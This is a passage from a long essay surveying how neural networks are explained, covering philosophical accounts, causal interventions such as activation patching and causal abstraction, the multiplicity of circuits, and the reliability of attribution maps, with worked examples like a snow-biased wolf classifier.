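Cao and Yamins want to know why a system has the parts it has, whereas attribution concerns why the classifier output "wolf" for this husky. Thompson's distinction between structural and triggering causes fits these two questions well. Structural causes, such as natural selection or teaching, prepare a system to be set off later, and triggering causes set it off. For the wolf classifier, the training photographs with snow behind every wolf are a structural cause, and the snow in the husky's photograph is the triggering cause.

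Knowing the structural cause would not have been enough to find the trigger. The training task was easy, and a classifier could have solved it using the snow, a pale area low in the photograph, or the animal's shape. The task alone shows that snow was available as a cue, but not that the classifier used it. Reasoning from constraints is therefore least useful for networks that have learned a shortcut.

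Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, take the same approach as Cao and Yamins. They observe that neuroscientists have long described what the nervous system does, and are getting better at explaining how, but less often ask why brains work the way they do. They propose training networks on tasks that humans perform and seeing when the networks come to resemble us. If a feature of human vision appears in networks trained for one task but not in those trained for others, that task is a plausible reason for the feature.

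Thompson also describes forms of explanation that do not trace what led up to an event. Textbooks explain a nerve impulse mechanistically, by describing how channels open and close in the cell's membrane. A functional explanation breaks an ability down into simpler ones, as an assembly line divides a complex job into easy steps. A minimal model leaves out most detail to show why systems that differ physically behave alike. Neuroscientists have used one to explain why nerve cells with very different chemistry respond to electrical current in the same way. Cao and Yamins's account of brains and networks is partly a minimal-model explanation, since they want to know why two such different things have similar responses.

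### Reasons that people can assess

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) focuses on people affected by a decision, such as a prisoner whom a program has scored as likely to reoffend. To challenge the score, the prisoner has to know what counted against them, in terms they can assess. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation is often good enough for this if it lets people predict the system's other outputs, even if it leaves out the computation.

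Zerilli compares this with the way we explain what people do. If a council bans tall buildings, it is far more useful to know that most councillors wanted to protect local parks and sports grounds than to scan their brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the same approach to machines, arguing that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli thinks it is worth speaking as if programs had beliefs whenever this makes them easier to predict, though he does not claim that they literally have them.

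In these terms, the wolf classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture had snow in it. Zerilli points out that this is all anyone needs to know to reject the label. He calls such explanations "justifying", meaning only that they purport to justify and that someone who knows the subject can judge whether they succeed. This is compatible with Buckner's distinction, because the snow does not justify the label "wolf". But people can see this only if someone describes the cause in terms of snow rather than weights.

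Zerilli cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) to show that a few factors can be enough for prediction. They studied a tool that uses 137 variables to score offenders, and he says they found that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the tool's scores. In fact they found that a formula with those two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Two methods can be equally accurate and still give many individuals different scores, so this finding does not show that the formula explains any of the tool's scores.

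A deeper problem with relying on prediction is that an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong cause. Zerilli says that successful predictions verify an explanation because they show that the factors it names were at work. But he also imagines a program that uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and never receives race as an input. An explanation that cited race might predict the program's scores well. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but still thinks it valuable because it reflects a real link between race and criminal records. Yet it would be wrong about what caused a prisoner's score, since a prisoner of another race with the same age and record would get the same score. A prisoner who believed it might also never think to check their record for errors.

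Zerilli allows that some decisions need more than a brief explanation. For example, a program may associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. A doctor who was told only "low risk, because of asthma" could not judge whether to follow the program's advice. When nobody knows the reason for a correlation, even a detailed account of the program may not show whether its decision was justified. Engineers repairing a faulty system also need to know more about how it works inside than the people it affects do.

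### Whether better prediction costs understanding

In V1, the Gabor formula is easier to understand than the deep network but predicts less accurately. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that models of what neural systems compute face this trade-off in general. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* presents her argument and rejects its conclusion.

Chirimuuta compares two methods of working out an arm's movement from recordings of the motor cortex. The older one, from 1986, simply adds up the preferred directions of individual neurons, giving more weight to those that are firing strongly. Its assumptions are partly false, but scientists can easily see how it works. The newer one, from 2012, is a deep-learning model that is more accurate but much harder to follow, partly because its weights were set by training rather than by a scientist. Chirimuuta argues that it would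 still be hard to follow if researchers wrote out all its equations, because these would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old model's, so nobody could tell at a glance what changing one term would do.

Crook and Kästner agree that simple models are easier to understand, but reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that a model is only a means to that. In their example, some behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model has two predictors, which he adds up perfectly in his head. Alice's has five, but she ignores one, sometimes mixes up the multipliers and gets some of the sums wrong. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner credit her with a better understanding of the behaviour, although he understands his model better.

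The example works partly because Alice's model is a weighted sum of a few numbers, simple enough for her to compute roughly in her head. Nobody can do that with a network that has millions of weights. Chirimuuta could also reply that Alice is actually using a simplified model with four terms, so her understanding still comes from something intelligible.

Crook and Kästner's better argument is that scientists rarely depend on a single model. They combine many models with graphs, experiments and written accounts, and each source limits how they can interpret the others. In one study, Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and some without it. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism held up better when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that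 of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers got evidence about what such a mechanism might do in a brain by comparing networks, without having to explain every weight in any of them.

A complicated network sometimes also contains a simple algorithm. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the part of an image classifier that detects curves and found that its more than 50,000 parameters carry out an algorithm that takes only a few sentences to describe. Chirimuuta's claim that the equations would remain unintelligible is therefore not true of every part of every network. Crook and Kästner do not claim that all networks can be analysed this way, and they say that whether complex models deepen our understanding is an empirical question.

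## The view that causal answers need interventions inside the system

The low-level causal facts about a network are already known, so Geiger and colleagues look for an account at a level people can use, such as a short algorithm. Such an algorithm is easy to invent, and it may give the same outputs as the network while being a "just-so" story about how the network produces them. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to know when an algorithm that people can follow also faithfully describes what happens inside the network.

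Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that to find out whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers have to change the network's internal states and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. On this view, attribution maps and feature visualisations are at best a first step, because they suggest hypotheses without testing them. The chapter is mostly about language models, which predict the next word or part of a word in a text.

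Buckner has therefore argued for both this view and the separation view. The two are compatible, because the chapter only sets a higher standard of evidence for causal answers. But that standard makes his earlier hopes for feature visualisation and attribution harder to sustain. Millière and Buckner also disagree with Erasmus and colleagues, saying that a complete mathematical description would be useless for explaining what a network does in a specific context.

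### Information that a network may not use

Millière and Buckner use Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed. They argue that two popular methods do not establish causation in this sense.

In probing, researchers train a small separate classifier to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

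The other is attribution. Many language models contain attention heads, components that pass information between words and give each word a score. Researchers have switched off many heads with little effect on performance, so a high score may not mean that the word mattered. Attribution maps for images also have problems.

Feature visualisation has a similar gap, since later layers may not use the unit it depicts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, cite Timo Freiesleben's conclusion that feature visualisation alone cannot support claims about what a part of a network does for the whole.

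Not every causal question requires interventions inside the system. LIME changes only the input, and a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab treats it as a causal test with two variables, the input and the output. Such a test can show that snow made the wolf classifier output "wolf". Internal interventions are needed to learn how the network produced that output, including which units carried the effect and what calculation led from the snow to the label.

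### Activation patching

The simplest internal intervention is ablation, which means switching off some units and seeing what gets worse. The results are often hard to interpret because networks spread information over many units, and one unit may help represent several unrelated things.

Activation patching is more precise, because it pastes in activations from another input, as in the example of the husky on grass. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps:

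1. Run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. The model outputs "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It outputs "Berlin".
3. Run it on the German sentence again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the French sentence.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries information that affects which capital the model names. Researchers repeat the test on many components to find the ones that affect the answer.

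Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of this research, measure the result as an indirect effect:

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here x is the input, V is the component, v is its normal value and v′ is the value the experimenter puts in. The "do" marks an intervention, and m is any measure of the output. If m is the probability of "Berlin", and replacing v with v′ lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.6.

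The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting the French value into the German run tests whether the component is enough to bring back "Paris", while putting the German value into the French run tests whether the model needs the component to output "Paris". A component can pass the first test and fail the second if another part of the network does the same job. Mueller and colleagues warn that the replacement value matters too, because setting components to zero picks out different ones than giving them values from another input.

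Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes could then read the position of the pieces from its activations, but this did not show that the network used that information. An intervention provided evidence that it did. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to encode a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network encodes each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and that they could change its predictions by simply adding a vector to the activations. Millière and Buckner treat these results as tentative evidence that such networks can learn a model of a small artificial world, but are more cautious about language models.

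### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Patching shows that a component matters, while causal abstraction is a theory of when a whole algorithm correctly describes a network. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with a unit or group of units in the network, and specify how to translate activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which make the same kind of swap as activation patching, but in both the algorithm and the network.

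The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first stores S = a + b and then adds c.

Given (1, 2, 3), the algorithm stores S = 3 and outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it stores S = 9 and outputs 15. If we put the second S into the first run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether a hidden unit in the network stores S, we save the unit's activation for (4, 5, 6), paste it in while the network processes (1, 2, 3), and see whether the output is 12. The unit could store S in another form, such as double its value, as long as the rest of the network treats it accordingly.

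An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis, but these numbers make a poor test. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so the network would also output 12 if the unit stored b + c. The Lab's own example uses a better first input, (1, 3, 5). The table shows what the network would output after the swap for different quantities the unit might store, assuming the rest of the sum reaches the output by another route.

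| What the unit carries | Swap into (1, 2, 3) | Swap into (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| a | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |

With the Lab's numbers, only a + b gives 14. But one success might be a coincidence, so the match has to hold for every pair of inputs before we can say the unit plays the role of S.

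If the output is wrong, this unit does not play that role by itself. The network might still compute a + b but store it in another unit or spread it over several, so one failure does not refute the hypothesis. To reject it, we would have to try every unit and group of units. This is easy with three hidden units, but the Lab says the number of possible matches in large networks is astronomical. Its researchers therefore use attribution and probes to decide which matches to test first, even if those methods prove nothing alone.

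Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still score badly because it computes the answers differently. Most results for large networks are below 100%, so researchers describe the match as approximate abstraction.

### How biologists find mechanisms

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Training determines what a network's parts do, so researchers can't learn this from its design. Biologists face the same problem with organisms. They break an ability into simpler functions, look for the part that performs each one, and test their ideas by interfering with the parts, for example by removing genes or stimulating brain areas.

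Their main example is the work of Cammarata and colleagues on curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1. The detector is a circuit, a set of units and connections that together do a particular job. The researchers first used feature visualisations to sort the units of the first five layers into families. Then they traced the connections backwards from the units that seemed to detect curves. They found that edge detectors feed into units for short lines, which feed into units for longer lines and simple curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

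Those units might instead have been responding to a few familiar curved objects. To check, the researchers made artificial images of curves and found that the units responded regardless of the curves' colour or filling. One researcher then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and its responses were very similar to those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

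The hand-built detector shows that the algorithm is enough to produce those responses. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because a different one might produce similar responses. The traced connections make a different algorithm less likely, since the hand-built detector has the same structure as the one in InceptionV1.

Kästner and Crook also describe a failure of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A map that highlighted the paper would be accurate, but would not explain why CLIP relies on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so they could predict that other labels would fool CLIP too.

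One worry about the comparison with biology is that decades of work have not produced a full account of the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers have full access to them. They admit that the work takes far more time, money and skill than running LIME, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. Millière and Buckner add that outsiders usually can't do this work on the leading commercial models, because their makers keep the weights private.

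The field still lacks common standards. Mueller and colleagues report that most studies use improvised evaluations and that many never define their causal units, which might be single neurons, attention heads or directions that span many neurons. They recommend judging a causal account by how little of the network it needs, how many cases it covers, whether it leaves other behaviour unchanged, and how faithful it is to the model. Researchers often measure faithfulness but seldom test whether an account holds for unfamiliar inputs. They also lack a reliable measure of whether people can understand an account.

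### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The main objection is that interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one.

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It learned the function perfectly.

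Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In one, they first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible circuit and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so without error. Then they interpreted each circuit by assigning its units logic gates that fitted their activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in all.

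In the other strategy, they started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to find where the network might implement it. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two algorithms had 159 different placements in the network, not counting any that another placement included.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to four gates, which fits the expectation that a network with more to compute has less spare capacity.

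They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. The whole network must have at least as many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and if a network stores the same value in two places, both placements may be correct, although Méloux and colleagues class them as incompatible. The finding that two different algorithms both passed every interchange test is harder to dismiss. In the addition example, a better choice of numbers distinguished a + b from b + c, but XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the slight noise the researchers added, so few better tests are available.

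One response Méloux and colleagues suggest is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. They cite a dispute over a method for finding where a network stores a variable. Critics showed that the method's interventions could activate pathways the network does not normally use. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control. This is a much weaker standard, because an explanation can meet it and may still be wrong about how the network normally works.

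People who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter tests. In these experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left many candidates. Méloux and colleagues think using causal abstraction more fully may help, because the theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Like Kästner and Crook, they also recommend checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence. They accept that a unique explanation may be impossible, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

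### Replies and later tests

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) soon proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which is that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if researchers may translate activations into variables in any way they like. They also tested language models with random weights on the task of identifying who received something in a sentence. These models had learned nothing, but they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with a complicated enough translation, so the accuracy came from the translation rather than the models.

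Researchers can avoid this by restricting the translation. Most published work allows only linear translations, which are roughly weighted sums of activations, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the triviality result does not apply to these. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also says that every network implements every algorithm only if translations are completely unconstrained. But there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and researchers have no agreed rule for how complicated a translation may be. Restricting translations also cannot fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found many explanations for their networks without elaborate translations.

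*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same Grenoble laboratory as the XOR study, takes its title from an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. It recommends also running every analysis on a network with random weights. If the random network yields an equally good explanation, the explanation of the trained network means little. The paper attributes much of the trouble with causal methods to networks that have several pathways, each sufficient for the same output. More varied interventions can help distinguish between the competing explanations, and where they fail, researchers should report all of them. Anyone who still believes that a network runs one true algorithm would need evidence that singles it out.

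It was also unclear whether the problem affects real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, outputting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words, or parts of words, were in the training text. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were interchangeable too. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

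So circuits that look different may be partial descriptions of one mechanism, which makes the 85 XOR circuits less worrying. This does not explain how two different algorithms could both pass, because Makou and colleagues compared circuits but did not count the algorithms that might fit each one. They too warn against treating a single circuit as proof of a unique mechanism.

Other recent results are mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers the suggestion that different circuits are interchangeable and reports that the circuits it studied are not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This result is more encouraging than the XOR study's, but it means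 researchers have to look for alternatives case by case.

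## Whether attribution maps identify what caused an output

An attribution map covers much less than a circuit does because it scores only the parts of an input. Anyone who can run the network can check the map without looking inside, for example by changing the highlighted part of a photograph and seeing whether the output changes. Two methods often highlight different parts of the same photograph, so we need to know what each one calculates to tell whether either has found a cause.

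### Four ways to score the parts of an input

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for one label, such as "wolf", when the input is x, and xᵢ is one feature of that input, such as a pixel or a patch. Three of the four methods also need a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For images, researchers often use a black picture.

Gradient saliency gives each feature the slope of the score at the input:

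gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The slope tells us how quickly the score would change if we changed the feature very slightly.

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the score drops:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

This tells us how much lower the score would be without that feature if everything else stayed the same.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. Their method fades the whole picture in from the baseline and adds up the slopes along the way:

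IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The result is this feature's share of the total change in the score as the picture fades in. The shares of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a network, the method starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It then averages over every possible order:

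Shapleyᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [f(earlier features and i) − f(earlier features)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n features, and features not yet switched keep their baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when that feature is switched after a random selection of the others. Shapley values are also complete. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, estimates them from samples and treats groups of pixels as single features.

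### Two small cases

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input to show how a gradient can miss a cause. Its output is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though raising the input from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

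- The gradient is 0, because the function is flat at 2.
- Occlusion gives f(2) − f(0) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- For integrated gradients, the input along the way is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1.

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in the input, so it can correctly be zero even when a larger change would alter the output. For example, a classifier that is already very confident of "wolf" may have a gradient near zero at every snowy pixel, even though removing all the snow would change the label. Sundararajan and colleagues count a zero gradient as a failure when the output would have been different at the baseline.

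Suppose a classifier outputs 1, for "wolf", if there is snow on the left or right of a picture, and we give it a picture with snow on both sides. If we grey out the left side, the output is still 1 because of the snow on the right, so occlusion gives the left side a score of 0. It gives the right side 0 for the same reason. A user who saw only these scores might conclude that the snow was irrelevant.

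Shapley values average each side's contribution over the two orders in which the sides can be added. If we add the left side first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and adding the right side then changes nothing. If we add the right side first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the left side changes nothing. Each side therefore gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 1/2.

Both methods are correct. With the right side of the picture present, the output did not depend on the left side, and the two sides together did account for the difference in output between this picture and a blank one. The methods disagree because "what would have happened without this?" and "how much did this contribute?" are different causal questions, and they have different answers when either of two causes would have been enough.

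Shapley values also have a limitation, which we can see by comparing three simple rules. In each case, both inputs are on, and both are off in the baseline.

| Rule | Output with both on | With either one off | With both off | Occlusion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When both inputs are on, their Shapley values are the same for OR and AND, although switching off one input changes the output of AND but not OR. For XOR, both values are zero, although switching off either input flips the output.

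Even two complete methods with the same baseline can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one throughout the path from the baseline, so it alone determines the output. Shapley values give 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

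### What the scores leave unsaid

The baseline can determine what a map highlights, but it is rarely reported with the map. If we explained the wolf classifier with a white baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be close to zero for every snowy pixel, so integrated gradients would give the snow almost no credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a score has meaning only relative to such choices, and that researchers should report them.

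One of these choices is what to put in place of an absent feature. The Shapley formula above inserts baseline values. Another version averages the output over all photographs that share the features still present. In the wolf classifier's training photographs, an animal with a wolf's muzzle always had snow behind it, so the second version would credit the muzzle even though the classifier ignored it. That result may interest someone studying wolf photographs, but it misidentifies what the classifier responded to.

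Sarpong and Commey also say that most attribution methods measure associations, not causal effects. This is a fair warning for anyone using an attribution map to learn about the world, since a model that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia does not show that asthma helps patients recover. But the claim is too strong when applied to the model itself. Setting a pixel to a new value and running the model again is an intervention on its input, and both the gradient and the occlusion score describe the results of such interventions.

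A weakness of these interventions is that photographs with grey rectangles in them look unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network's score may fall for that reason alone.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, block by block, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. If a method reveals what the network learned, its maps should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

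Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which combines the activations of a late layer into a coarse heat map. Maps from Guided Backprop barely changed, even when every weight was random. This method calculates a gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the network, which makes the pictures cleaner. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, also barely changed.

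The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each slope by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so with a black baseline even random slopes produce something that looks like the picture.

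In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop maps for these networks still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if it were evidence for the answer. Some of the maps in the study also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network.

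In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to how the test was done. They point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. In that case, an accurate method should give similar maps for both networks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso. To do well, a network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but they doubt that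 the test can tell the existing methods apart.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. First, maps score better the more they change, and random noise changes the most, so a noisy method can get an excellent score while being uninformative. Second, randomizing some layers leaves part of the network's original behavior intact. For example, if lower layers with their trained weights still don't respond to a smooth lake, a faithful map shouldn't highlight it either. In ResNet-34, a network in which some connections skip layers, giving one layer random weights left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original ones.

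Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies. By this measure, Guided Backprop was substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered. They conclude that researchers can use the randomisation test to check whether a map responds to the network at all, but not to rank the methods that pass. They accept that blurring is also imperfect, because altering the regions in another way could give different results.

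The criticism weakens the verdict on Guided Backprop more than it weakens the warning about judging maps by their appearance. People cannot tell by looking at a map of a bird whether it came from a trained network, which is still a good reason not to choose a method because its maps look attractive.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell us

A mathematical result raises a more general doubt. Consider three functions that all equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

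| Function | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 | Gradient at 2 | Integrated gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | Output rises | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | No change | 0 | 1 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | Output falls | −1 | 1 |

Because x is the only feature, any complete attribution method must assign it the whole difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 1 in each case. A reader who saw only this score could not tell whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

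Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this happens with large models too. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

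The theorem concerns a user who wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes within some range around its present value. For instance, would a higher income raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan? The user looks at the attribution scores and decides. Let specificity be the chance of deciding correctly when the first answer is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

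specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 1/2 for each. So does always giving the second answer, with 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this last condition unless they are very small.

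The proof uses the same construction as the table. It starts with a function that has any chosen behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, and bends it far from the input until the baseline output produces the desired score. This is possible because, by completeness, the score follows from the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the constructed model can depend on just one of them. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive the same score, so no rule for reading the scores can tell them apart.

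Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That does not follow in general, as the XOR rule shows.

The theorem does not cover every case. The gradient reliably answers questions about extremely small changes, and all the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. A user can always test a feature's effect directly, though slowly, by running the model many times with different values of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would show whether any of ten watermark pixels affects the output. This test would raise no false alarms and have a better than 90% chance of catching a real effect.

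The theorem applies only to complete attribution methods, so Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not cover the gradient, occlusion or LIME, which are not complete, but it does not guarantee that they work either.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every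 method did about as well as chance.

The image result is less damaging than it sounds because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. People who look at a map usually want to know whether a larger region, such as the snow, affected the output, and the experiment did not test regions of that size.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a newer theorem with a computer-checked proof.

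The 2026 paper shows that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose snow on the ground and a pale sky always appear together. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on the snow, and the next may produce one that relies on the sky. A faithful ranking has to change with the classifier, so it cannot be stable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn which feature matters in general, but it is harmless for someone explaining one particular classifier, because the change in ranking reflects a real difference between the classifiers.

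### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often gave conflicting results. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% ran into such conflicts in their daily work and had no principled way to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

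The small cases suggest that much of this conflict can arise without any method being mistaken. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated part of the comparison and reached a similar conclusion, attributing most of the disagreement to differences in how the methods measure effects and less to differences in quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly across all its tasks and measures, so there is no simple list of methods that conflict.

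Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the choice depends on which mathematical properties someone prefers. That is true only until the user settles on a question. For example, whether the label would have changed without the snow on the left has a factual answer, which we can find by running the classifier again with the snow removed.

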